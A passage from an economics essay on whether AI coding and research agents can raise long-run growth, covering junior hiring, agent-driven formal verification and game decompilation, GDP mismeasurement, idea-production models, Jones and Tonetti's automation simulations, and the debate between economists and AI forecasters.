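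These results can all be true, because a firm can stop hiring beginners without changing the pay or hours of its existing staff. The larger doubt is whether AI caused the American decline. The decline began in late 2022, when programmers had autocomplete and an early chatbot but no useful agents. Interest rates had just risen, and technology firms were cutting back after a hiring boom during the pandemic. Allowing for firm-wide shocks removes some of the effect of these other causes, but a firm that needs to save money may cut junior hiring first whether or not it uses AI.

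Agents might hurt beginners in particular, because firms used to give juniors small, well-specified tasks, which agents now do well. Senior staff have always done the specifying and reviewing. Early experiments suggested the opposite. In one that Rinehart describes, law students used GPT-4 and the weakest improved the most. But those students were still doing the task themselves, whereas a manager can give an agent the whole task. Jones, in slides on the economics of AI, argues that wages can stay high for a while for people who do tasks that machines can't, such as radiologists. That protects a senior developer better than a graduate who hasn't yet learned to do those tasks.

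These data all predate the agents of 2026, and the evidence since then is thinner. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, reports that developers and small software businesses are seeing job opportunities disappear, but that is an impression from a few people. Even a severe loss of programming jobs would be hard to see in national growth. If 1% of a country's workers lost their jobs and never found others, output would be permanently lower by roughly 1% or 2%, which is also a level effect.

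### Work that was never worth its cost

Brooks thought that proving code correct, also called formal verification, took too much labour, and for decades it did. The standard example is seL4, the core of an operating system. According to the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann in *Prediction* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years, or half a working day per line. For most programs the proof would have cost more than the bugs it prevented. Kleppmann adds that developers had little reason to pay for it anyway, since bugs mostly hurt users.

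In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced machine-checked proofs for 123 open-source libraries, collections of ready-made code that other programs use. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see if it crashes. Anthropic and its partner Theorem turned 239 of these tests into mathematical statements that the compiled program will finish normally, without a crash or a memory error, on any input under 64 megabytes. Claude wrote the proofs, and a small, trusted part of a program called Rocq checked them. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, gives the total as a billion lines of proof code, compared with 200,000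 for the seL4 operating system kernel.

The seL4 team proved that its code does what the specification requires, whereas Anthropic's proofs show only that certain test programs don't crash. Those proofs also rely on a simplified model of one type of chip and of Linux, and a library could pass and still give wrong answers.

Hobbyists have done something similar with video games. Decompiling a game means recreating its source code from the released program, and it used to take a group of volunteers years. On 15 October 2026 decomp.dev, a website that tracked this work, announced that it was closing. Its administrator told users that AI had made the job so easy that it had broken the community. But much of the speed comes from earlier human work. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains that volunteers had already spent five or six years on many of these games, and that AI has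 mostly finished the last part.

One project shows why these jobs suit agents. *500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes three months of rebuilding a first-person shooter with AI agents. After the first month, four agents had rebuilt about 80% of the game. It started up, showed its menu and loaded maps. The code was easy to read but wrong in many places, because the agents had invented some of the game's logic and left out other parts. One of the four was supposed to review the others' work, but it accepted the explanations in their comments without checking them against the original game.

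Heumann concluded that the agents needed an automatic pass-or-fail check that compared each rebuilt function with the original. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* reports that 83% of the functions matched byte for byte by the end, and identifies the game as the 2009 *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2*.

Both the proofs and the games can be checked automatically, so an agent can fail a thousand times using only computing time, and nobody has to read the failures. People had also already decided what to build. The original game serves as a complete specification, and the fuzz tests already defined what counts as a crash. TechSpot points out that the same method works wherever old and new outputs can be compared, such as when a bank replaces decades-old code.

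Most software has no original to compare it with. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, writing the specification becomes the bottleneck. They work for a firm that sells verification, so they have an interest in this claim, but Kleppmann had predicted the same thing. He also thinks that writing a specification is far quicker than writing a proof by hand, so the total effort should still fall a lot.

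If a library's owner wouldn't pay $1 million for a proof but will pay $20,000, the proof is worth something between those amounts to that owner. The total gain from all the projects that become worthwhile as the price p falls from 1 to 0.1 is the area under the demand curve, ∫p^(−ε)dp. The table shows this gain if people spend 2% of GDP on software at the old price.

| ε | Saving on software people already bought | Gain from newly worthwhile software | Total, as a share of GDP |
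|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| 1 | 1.8% | 2.8% | 4.6% |
| 1.5 | 1.8% | 6.8% | 8.6% |

If ε is high, most of the benefit comes from things that nobody makes today, so a study that times people on their old tasks would miss it. Even then, a gain of 8.6% spread over ten years adds about 0.8 percentage points to annual growth during those years and nothing afterward. The table may understate the value of proofs, because a developer's willingness to pay leaves out the benefit to users.

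### What GDP leaves out

GDP counts what people and firms pay for, so it can miss much of the gain from cheap software. Suppose a household pays $240 a year for a set of office programs, switches to one of the free AI-written clones that Koebler describes, and spends the $240 on restaurant meals. Total spending hasn't changed, so GDP doesn't rise, but the household now has the meals as well as the software.

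An app that someone builds for their own use doesn't count toward GDP either, just as a home-cooked dinner doesn't. A program that a firm writes for itself does count, but statisticians value it at what it cost to write, so if an agent cuts that cost tenfold, the same program may be recorded as much less investment. Some of the benefit enters GDP later, for example when better software lets a bank charge less. The benefit of software that fits its user better is harder to measure. If a physiotherapist replaces a general booking program with one designed around her clinic and pays the same price, the price statistics will probably record no improvement.

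Counting these benefits would raise the level of output, but it would raise the long-run growth rate only if they grew faster than GDP forever. If they went from nothing to 5% of GDP over ten years, true growth would be 2.5% a year for that decade instead of 2%, then return to 2%. Adding half a point to annual growth for a century would require uncounted benefits worth more than 60% of GDP by the end, and their share would have to keep rising to sustain the faster growth.

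GDP also missed most of what people gained from earlier inventions such as antibiotics, free television and web search, so the old 2% was probably too low. With such benefits included, agents would make growth faster than in the past only if they produce more benefit that GDP misses, relative to GDP, than those inventions did. That is possible, since software costs almost nothing to copy and people can now make their own, but people have limited time each day to use it.

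### Harm can come sooner than the benefits

Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may also make its harms arrive sooner, because damaging a single link can stop the whole chain. Jones gives the example of a criminal using an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology lab.

Conversable Economist quotes Jones's example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings had become brittle in the cold. Improving every other part of the shuttle would not have saved the crew. The economist Michael Kremer named his O-ring model of production after the accident. In the model, the quality of each task multiplies the value of all the others.

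Suppose a payment system has 100 parts, each of which independently works 99.9% of the time, and the system fails if any part fails. The system then works about 90% of the time. If agents make 50 of the parts perfect, that rises to 95%, but an attacker who disables any one part reduces it to zero.

Anthropic gives a similar reason for its verification project, saying that AI can now easily find and exploit the bugs in most software. Proofs help defenders because they rule out a whole class of bugs, while an ordinary fix removes only one. But a proof protects only what the specification covers, so an attacker can still look for a flaw outside it or trick an employee into giving away a password.

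Real economies are also less fragile than the payment system in the example, because banks keep backups, shops can take cash, and engineers repair what breaks. If an attack stopped all work in a country for a week, the country would lose about 2% of a year's output. Much cheaper software would add 2.7% every year at ε = 0.5, so the country could still come out ahead within a year, as long as the attacks didn't keep happening. Jones's virology lab example is more worrying, because an escaped virus would keep spreading after the lab had fixed its computers.

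## Does faster research raise growth for good?

Scientists and engineers also use coding agents to analyse data, run simulations and test designs. Many people therefore expect AI, unlike a better loom or tractor, to raise the growth rate itself. They argue that ideas drive long-run growth and that AI helps people find them.

Most economists accept that ideas drive long-run growth. Economists call ideas non-rival because any number of people can use the same one at once. Every farmer in the world can use the same method of breeding wheat, while a tractor can pull only one plough at a time. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) explains growth through this property, which the economist Paul Romer put at the centre of the theory. An economy that doubles its workers and machines roughly doubles its output. If its stock of ideas grows too, output more than doubles, because every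 worker can use the new ideas.

It is less clear that a better research tool raises the growth rate permanently.

### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope?

Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, contrast the light bulb, whose boost to growth faded once everybody had one, with two inventions that had more lasting effects. The dynamo, which generates electricity, is their example of a general-purpose technology, one that spreads widely, keeps improving and sets off other inventions. Each of those inventions raises growth temporarily, and because these effects overlap, growth stays high for longer. The compound microscope is their example of an invention of a method of invention, which makes research more efficient.

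Baily and colleagues find that generative AI has traits of both a general-purpose technology, like the dynamo, and a tool for making discoveries, like the microscope. They call this an encouraging sign for the level of productivity, but say the contribution to growth depends on how fast the economy reaches that higher level.

The history of the microscope is a reason for caution about expecting a permanent rise in growth. In the seventeenth century, people using early microscopes saw cells and bacteria within a span of about 15 years. Nobody saw a virus until the 1930s, with the electron microscope. If researchers first make the discoveries that a tool puts within reach, and the remaining ones are harder, the tool's effect on growth will fade.

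### How hard is the next idea?

Economists describe this with an equation for the growth of ideas:

Ȧ/A = c·R^λ·A^(−β)

A is the stock of ideas, which economists usually measure by TFP, and Ȧ/A is its yearly growth rate. R is research effort, which better tools or more researchers can raise, and c is a constant. λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated work. At λ = 1, doubling research effort doubles the growth rate, and below 1 the gain is smaller because some researchers repeat each other's work. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 3, the same effort produces an eighth of the old growth rate once the stock of ideas has doubled.

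Growth can stay steady only if effort rises fast enough to make up for the growing difficulty. The long-run growth rate of ideas is therefore λ times the growth rate of effort, divided by β. The amount of effort does not affect this rate. With λ = 1, β = 3 and effort growing 3% a year, ideas grow 1% a year. Economists call this model semi-endogenous because growth comes from research that people choose to do, but its long-run rate depends on how fast the supply of researchers grows.

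Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) give the best-known evidence for a positive β in *Are ideas getting harder to find?* The number of transistors that fit on a chip has doubled about every two years for decades, but keeping that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the US economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues estimate that research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while TFP growth has slowed, and that β is about 3.

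For chips, β is far lower. Density grew about 35% a year while research effort grew about 7%, which makes β about 0.2. Each doubling of density made the next only about 15% harder, but chips went through more than 20 doublings. At β = 0.2, a tenfold rise in effort would eventually lift the stock of ideas to 100,000 times its old trend, if physics allowed it. So the effect of a research tool depends heavily on the field, which is one reason research on AI itself gets so much attention.

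### Ten times the effort, once

Suppose a new tool makes every researcher in every field ten times as productive overnight and then never improves. Apart from that jump, research effort keeps growing 3% a year, as it did before, with λ = 1 and β = 3. The growth rate of ideas jumps from 1% to 10%, because effective effort is ten times as large and the next idea is not yet any harder to find. But ideas now accumulate faster, so new ones also become harder to find faster.

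The table compares this economy with one where effort never jumps but grows 6% a year instead of 3%.

| Year | Idea growth after a tenfold jump | Stock of ideas relative to old trend | Idea growth if effort grows 6% a year | Stock of ideas relative to old trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.00 | 1.0% | 1.00 |
| 10 | 3.0% | 1.49 | 1.3% | 1.01 |
| 30 | 1.6% | 1.85 | 1.7% | 1.13 |
| 50 | 1.3% | 2.00 | 1.9% | 1.33 |
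| 100 | 1.0% | 2.12 | 2.0% | 2.16 |
| Long run | 1.0% | 2.15 | 2.0% | no limit |

The tenfold jump raises the level of ideas but doesn't permanently raise their growth rate. The stock of ideas settles at about 2.15 times its old trend (the cube root of ten), because at that point ideas are ten times as hard to find. That gain equals about 77 years of progress at the old pace. After a decade, ideas are still growing three times as fast as before the tool arrived.

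Faster growth in effort has almost no visible effect for a decade, but it doubles the long-run growth rate. The economy with 6% growth in effort overtakes the other economy after about 98 years.

A series of tenfold jumps would also raise growth for good. If one arrived every ten years, effort would grow about 30% a year and idea growth would settle at around 9%. But when a tool speeds up only one part of research, the other parts limit the gain. If researchers spend 30% of their time coding and σ is 0.5, a tenfold coding speed-up multiplies their output by 1.58, which eventually raises the stock of ideas 17% above trend. A second tenfold coding speed-up would raise the stock to only 23% above trend.

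Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which automation produces more ideas and those ideas lead to more automation. Growth does speed up, but if AI continues the pattern of past automation, Jones and Tonetti find that it reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. The tasks still left to people hold it back, in research as well as in production. (The result is very different if machines eventually take over every task.)

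### Why not Romer's model?

In Romer's 1990 model, β is zero. A research team of a given size always adds the same percentage to the stock of ideas, because each researcher builds on everything discovered so far. A tenfold rise in effort would then take idea growth from 1% to 10% and keep it there. If Romer was right, a coding agent that made researchers permanently more productive would raise growth for good.

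Jones objected in 1995 that Romer's model doesn't fit the historical record. The number of American scientists and engineers doing research had risen about fivefold since 1950, so the model implied that growth should have too, but growth hadn't risen at all. The model also requires β to be exactly zero. If β is positive, the boost to growth eventually fades, and if β is negative, growth keeps accelerating even with a constant number of researchers.

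Other economists defended the idea by suggesting that a growing economy makes more kinds of product, which spreads its researchers more thinly. Total research effort could then rise without raising growth, because the effort on each product stays the same, but a lasting increase in effort per product would still raise growth permanently. If they were right, a given amount of research on chips should be as productive as ever. To test this, Bloom and colleagues looked at particular products and industries as well as the whole economy, and found research productivity falling sharply for chips too.

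Critics have since questioned the measurements. TFP falls in a recession because factories stand idle, even though the stock of ideas hasn't shrunk. A study that follows one line of research, such as fitting more transistors on a chip, also misses the gains researchers make by switching from a less productive line to a new one. These objections make the estimate of β much less certain. They help Romer's model less, because its defenders would still have to explain why such a large increase in research effort brought no lasting rise in growth.

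*Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* points out that falling research productivity doesn't mean growth has to stop. Growth can continue as long as research effort keeps growing. For decades rich countries raised research effort faster than their populations grew, by sending more people to university and more graduates into research. They can't do that forever, and birth rates are falling, so Jones thinks growth could slow markedly. He sees AI that replaces or assists researchers as one of the forces that might prevent this, in line with his Red Queen theory.

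### What scientists do with the time they save

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain and analysed 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk.

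Checking uses up some of the saved time. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that 46% of those who save time spend more than a quarter of it checking what the AI produced. A scientist who works 45 hours, saves seven and spends a quarter of the saving on checks has about five hours left for extra work, and so gets about 13% more done. If every researcher in the world gained that much, the stock of ideas would be about 4% above trend in the long run, according to the idea equation. This is a rough estimate based on self-reports, and Hall notes that the survey's online panels may have included too many heavy users of AI.

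A growing backlog has some value, because a lab that can run ten experiments a year does better choosing from 100 plausible hypotheses than from 20, if somebody can tell which are the most promising. The study didn't measure the quality of the hypotheses, though Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that many of them seem worth considering. About half the scientists said that AI pushed them towards safer projects. That would be a bad sign for growth, since one risky hypothesis that succeeds may add more than a long list of safe ones.

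Usage records also show that scientists use AI unevenly across tasks. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) classified 207,000 research sessions from August and September 2026. Researchers mostly used Claude to analyse data and write, and much less to generate ideas and collect data, the tasks they had rated most important. Claude did almost none of the physical work. Liao, Shan and Chatterji's *Science at the Frontier* (2026) found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages to ChatGPT.

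Anthropic's economists also estimated that research output in statistics and computer science would be about twice its current level with today's AI, and 15 or 16 times if AI took over every step that isn't physical. They present both figures as scenarios, not forecasts. Even if research output rose 16-fold across all of science, at β = 3 the stock of ideas would end up about 2.5 times its old trend level, and growth would return to its old rate.

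### Thirty-two problems in six months

Mathematics has moved much faster than the rest of science. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics, with the help of the company's internal Claude models. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, more than between 1992 and 2025 combined. The earlier record for a single year was four.

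The cost per result has fallen too. In October, OpenAI published results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly estimate the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. If each failed attempt cost as much, including the failures raises the cost to between about $1,000 and $11,000 per result, at most a month or so of a mathematician's pay.

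This looks a lot like the start of the worked example, when effort has jumped but ideas have not yet become harder to find. At the recent pace, the other 68 problems on the list would be solved in about 13 months. Presumably the last of them will be harder than the first, though mathematicians will also pose new ones. We can't tell from six months of data how fast the difficulty is rising.

Mathematics also suits AI unusually well because, as with rebuilding old video games, a computer can check the work. A program such as Lean can check every step of a formal proof, so the model's roughly 3,600 failures in OpenAI's project used up only computing time. In biology, a prediction of what a protein does remains a guess until somebody makes the protein and tests it in a living system. Codreanu told Gamble that computational fields can "close the entire loop in silico", meaning on a computer, but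 that a wet lab can't. Nearly a quarter of the scientists in the survey named physical experiments or data collection as their main constraint, and the share was closer to a third in the physical sciences and engineering.

Even in mathematics, solving more problems may not add equally to what people understand. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, dynomight (2026), a blogger who does mathematics, reports being only about 50% more productive, although AI often finishes in minutes what used to take hours. Ideas for theorems and clear explanations still take time. Dynomight suspects the gain is limited partly because the work still follows the old routine, much as early electric factories kept their old shafts. In *The End of Mathematics*, the mathematician Litt (2026) tells a story, not meant as a prediction, in which AI becomes far better than people at mathematics and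 progress stalls anyway.

Most new theorems will also take a long time to affect incomes, if they ever do. New medicines, materials and machines affect incomes sooner, but they need physical tests. Automated labs could speed up these tests, though James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that such labs can mostly do only some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. A trial of whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years will still take at least five years.

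## What would push growth well above its trend?

The boost to growth from a jump in research effort fades partly because people still have to do some of the work. Growth could stay well above 2% if machines did that work as well. That would require automation to keep spreading to new tasks and machines to keep improving at the tasks they already do. Firms would also have to be able to build AI workers the way they build machines, and pay for them out of the extra output.

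Building AI workers matters so much because it removes the diminishing returns that make thrift a level effect. Suppose output is proportional to K^0.4·L^0.6, a common assumption in which K is the stock of machines and L is the number of workers. Doubling the machines then raises output by only 32%, because the same people have to run them all. But if AI and robots could do every job, a country that doubled its machines would also double its workforce, and output would double. Output would then follow

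Y = B·K

where K includes the AI workers and B is the yearly output from each dollar of machines.

If machines did all the work, a country that invests a share s of its output and loses a fraction d of its machines to wear each year would grow by s·B − d a year, where B is the yearly output from each dollar of machines. Jones and Tonetti assume that s is 20%, d is 5% and the economy has $2.50 of machines for each dollar of output, so B is 0.4. Growth is then 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05 = 3%, the same rate they assume for the American economy today, with 2% from income per person and 1% from population. So replacing everybody with machines would not by itself speed up growth, but better machines would. If B doubled to 0.8, growth would be 11%, and at 1.6 it would be 27%.

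Research raises B, and a bigger economy can pay for more research. With the earlier values for the idea equation (λ = 1 and β = 3), doubling research effort eventually raises the stock of ideas by 26%. Ideas are non-rival, so they improve every machine at once. A country that doubled both its machines and its research would therefore end up with about 2.5 times the output, which is the superlinear case. It could then afford more of both, and the next doubling would come sooner.

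### One job that always needs people

Jones and Tonetti consider an economy in which machines eventually do 95% of tasks in unlimited amounts, but people always have to do the other 5%, which are necessary. Their examples of tasks that may need people for decades include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. If those tasks make up 5% of costs, output ends up 3.6 times as high at σ = 0.3 and 20 times as high at σ = 0.5. Growth then falls to the rate at which people get better at the last 5%, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year, well below today's 2%.

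The argument goes back to *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* by Aghion, Jones and Jones, which treats AI as the latest stage in 200 years of automation. According to the summary in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), they found that AI that replaced people in research could in principle bring a singularity, but that sectors that are hard to improve keep growth bounded.

Bayesian Investor's blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that growth may not need the tasks left to people. Building a chip factory doesn't require professional footballers, so robots could keep multiplying while people did the caring and the sport. This argument is more convincing about the number of machines than about GDP. If people keep wanting human carers, an ever larger share of spending goes to them as everything else gets cheaper, and measured growth slows, as in Baumol's account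 of concerts. If the tasks left to people included one in mining or power generation, growth would slow more, because building machines would slow too.

### Ben Jones's ceiling

Ben Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, applied the weak-link argument to research and development in 2025. Boaz Barak gives a simplified version of the model in the Windows on Theory post. People still do a fraction ρ (rho) of the tasks, and AI does the rest λ times as productively. (This λ is unrelated to the one in the idea equation.) Overall productivity rises by a factor of

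1 / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/λ)

By Amdahl's law, the gain can never exceed 1/ρ. If people keep a tenth of the tasks, even infinitely productive AI makes research only ten times as productive. A large gain therefore requires both a smaller ρ and a larger λ.

Barak asks what happens if both ρ and λ improve every year. In his fast case, ρ falls to a quarter of its previous value each year and λ rises tenfold. He bases the rise in λ on the falling price of a given level of AI ability. He bases the fall in ρ on METR's finding that the length of task AI can complete keeps doubling, at a pace he rounds to every six months, or fourfold a year. He assumes that the share of tasks taking a person longer than T hours is proportional to 1/T, so when AI can complete tasks four times as long, a quarter as many are left for people.

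Barak calls this very aggressive and arguably unrealistic. He thinks it more reasonable to assume that ρ falls about 9% a year. The table adds a third case, based on American history. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33% of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023, so the share left to people shrank about 1.7% a year. In all three cases λ rises tenfold a year and people start with all the tasks.

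| Year | ρ falls to a quarter each year | ρ falls 9% a year | ρ falls 1.7% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 1.1 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 13.9 | 1.2 | 1.03 |
| 10 | over a million | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| 25 | | 10.8 | 1.5 |

Research becomes ten times as productive in about two years in the fast case, 24 years in the middle one and 135 at the historical pace. Barak also works out a fuller condition from Jones's paper for "transformative" AI, which makes productivity growth ten times as fast. This condition is easier to meet, since people's share of the tasks only has to fall below about 47% once AI is very cheap. That takes 8 years if their share falls 9% a year and 44 years if it falls 1.7% a year.

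The price of AI matters much less than its spread. If λ stopped at 10 and ρ kept falling 9% a year, the gain after 25 years would still be 5.5. The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on how fast ρ falls. Barak's estimate of that rate rests on the assumption that long tasks are the only ones AI can't do. It also measures what AI could do, and Barak notes that people may take far longer to hand the work over. According to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, electric lighting and the personal computer each took about 30 years to reach half of American households. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI use is growing rapidly but that most American firms still use it lightly or not at all.

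### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which a fixed share of output pays for research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks. They run the model with two rates of machine improvement. In one, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have across American private business since 1950. In the other, every machine in the economy improves as fast as computers have, 9.5 points a year faster than people.

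In the March 2026 draft, growth at the private-business speed reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% above the old trend. Whether machines eventually take over every task or permanently leave 3% of them to people makes almost no difference for the next 75 years, but it determines whether growth later explodes or falls.

In Jones and Tonetti's simulation at the computer industry's speed, growth passes 6% in 2030 and is near 10% in 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones and Tonetti find it notable that this takes 40 years even at that speed. The dates already look too early, because the simulation starts in 2020 with income per person growing 4.2% a year, and American growth since then has been far lower.

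The numbers have moved from draft to draft. The table compares the January draft, the March draft and Jones's slides from May.

| | January | March | May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above trend in 2040, private-business speed | 4% | 3% | 4% |
| Income above trend in 2060, private-business speed | 19% | 13% | 15% |
| Growth in 2040, computer speed | | 9.6% | 13.0% |
| Income in 2050 as a multiple of trend, computer speed | | 7.4 | 23.5 |

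In January, Jones and Tonetti estimated that machines were improving at least 5 points a year faster than people. By March their estimate for private business was 3.6 points, and their projected gains had shrunk too. They had warned from the start that the numbers would change, and they issued another version in November 2026. The slow case has been fairly stable throughout, but a few months of revision tripled projected 2050 income in the fast case.

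Jones has been a paid employee of the AI company Anthropic, on leave from Stanford, since 30 June 2026, according to the author's note in *AI与我们的经济未来* (Jones, 2026), a Chinese translation of his latest article. Anthropic approached him after he had finished the article, according to the same note.

### How much depends on σ

Jones and Tonetti sum up the feedback in a single number, Φ (phi). If output rises 1%, the extra research and automation that it pays for eventually raise output per person by a further Φ%. When Φ is below 1, each round is smaller than the last and growth settles at a steady rate. When Φ is above 1, each round is bigger and growth explodes. This holds in their middle scenario, where the share of tasks left to people keeps shrinking but never quite reaches zero. They give an approximate formula:

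Φ ≈ (h + x/(1 − σ)) / g

Here h is how fast people improve at their tasks (0.5% a year), x is how fast the share of tasks left to people shrinks, and g is the economy's starting growth rate (3%). The table applies the formula to different values of σ, with x at 1.7% for private business and 4% for computers.

| σ | Φ at private-business speed | Φ at computer speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 1.65 |
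| 0.2 | 0.88 | 1.83 |
| 0.3 | 0.98 | 2.07 |
| 0.5 | 1.30 | 2.83 |
| 0.61 | 1.62 | 3.59 |

At the computer industry's speed, growth eventually explodes whatever σ is. At the private-business speed, the dividing line for explosive growth is at σ ≈ 0.32, and Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, which puts the economy almost exactly on the line. With their exact value for Φ, 0.95, growth would eventually settle at 19% a year, but only after far more than a century.

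Most other models of AI and growth put σ above that line, between 0.5 and 0.67, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). So economists who agree about everything else can predict either steady growth or an explosion because of a difference in σ that the data can't settle. The estimate of x matters even more. If automation has spread half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, Φ at σ = 0.3 falls to 0.57 and growth settles at about 1.3% a year, below today's rate.

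The table holds x fixed, but changing σ also changes Jones and Tonetti's estimates of how fast machines have improved, so a full recalculation would give somewhat different numbers. By July 2026 the paper used σ = 0.2, according to Bayesian Investor, and growth in its fast case reached 13% by 2040. That is faster than in the March draft, even though a lower σ slows growth, so some other input must have changed.

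### Who expects faster growth, and what economists reply

Forecasts from people in the AI industry are far higher than these. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, list several, including 10–15% a year from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and 30% or more from the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner. Moll and Imas, both economists, think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest a baseline of 4–5% for total GDP. They expect AI's abilities to keep growing extremely fast, but think the gains will reach GDP only after long and unpredictable delays. Their baseline is still faster than Jones and Tonetti's slow case, where total growth reaches only about 3.5% by 2075 (2.5% from income per person and 1% from population).

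**AI workers as capital.** In their 2023 review, Erdil and Besiroglu rely on the loop described at the start of this section, and add that an AI workforce could grow much faster than any human population. They also expect a large burst of output if AI takes over many tasks within a few years. They consider nine objections, including regulation and physical bottlenecks, and judge that most are unlikely to be decisive. They conclude that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that nobody should be highly confident of it. Moll and Imas mainly dispute the timing, and say they are not arguing about 2080 or 2100.

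**Investment that pays for itself.** In GATE, a model built by the research institute Epoch AI, firms invest in computing power, which lets AI do more tasks, and the added output pays for further investment. GATE sets σ at 0.61, high enough for this feedback to dominate in the table above. The feedback also depends on there being enough demand for the added output. Quiggin (2026), in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, points out that spending on information technology has stayed a roughly constant share of the economy for decades, because demand has grown about as fast as prices have fallen. If that continues, AI will transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and much of the money now going into data centres will be lost. Quiggin finds this outcome a little more plausible at the moment, but says nobody can tell.

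**Research fields that speed each other up.** Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Tom Houlden and Anton Korinek study links between research fields. Better chips and software provide more automated researchers, who then improve chips, software and everything else. In the idea equation, a field whose researchers are all machines speeds itself up if λ is greater than β, because each improvement adds more research effort than the next idea needs. Chips easily meet this condition, with β at about 0.2, but the economy as a whole does not, with β at about 3. The outcome therefore depends on how much the fast fields help the slow ones. Economists who stress weak links reply that slow sectors would still hold back the whole economy, however fast AI improved. But *Bridging Distant Ideas* describes a 2026 model with linked fields that can reach a singularity despite bottlenecks, provided that automation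 spreads fast enough.

**Innovation aimed at bottlenecks.** In Jones and Tonetti's model, each new idea improves machines at every task at once. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that inventors would target the bottlenecks because removing them would be the most profitable. If nursing were the last thing holding back a very rich economy, a robot nurse would be worth trillions of dollars. But teaching and nursing have been getting more expensive relative to factory goods for a century, and no one has yet built a machine that does either job. Jones and Tonetti's automation rates also come from a period when inventors already had this incentive, so the data include some of its effect. Coey's case is therefore strongest if AI gives inventors new abilities rather than a stronger motive.

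Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model as a third input beside machines and people. That might change less than it seems, because Jones and Tonetti already let a machine completely replace a person at any task it can do. In their model, a digital worker is one more kind of machine. A realistic version would still need to let AI workers take over tasks much faster than tractors or mainframes did. Coey accepts that such extensions are far easier to propose than to build.

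Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because general-purpose robots should match a typical worker by around the end of this decade. Growth would then no longer depend on human labour, so σ between human and machine tasks would stop mattering, and the remaining limits would be things like energy. Bayesian Investor argues that robot software already learns well enough and that the remaining work is mostly ordinary hardware engineering. Jones gives the counterexample of self-driving cars. Driverless vehicles finished a desert race organised by DARPA, the American defence research agency, in 2005, but more than twenty years later people still do most of the driving.

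Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that the two groups stay far apart even when they have an incentive to find common ground, and suggests that they start from different beliefs about how the world changes. Evidence on how quickly AI is taking over work other than coding would help narrow the gap.

### How far has AI spread beyond coding?

The best measure of this so far is the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in October 2025. *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes how it works. The index consists of 240 real projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork, in 23 fields that include architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. The projects took the freelancers a median of 11.5 hours and an average of 28.9. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and must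 deliver finished work. Human judges compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The score is the share of projects that pass.

| Date | Best agent | Projects passed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The last figure comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). It means the share of projects agents couldn't do fell from 97.5% to 58.7% in 13 months, or by about 37% a year. That pace is between Barak's two cases and faster than any in Jones and Tonetti's historical analysis. Most of the fall has come since July.

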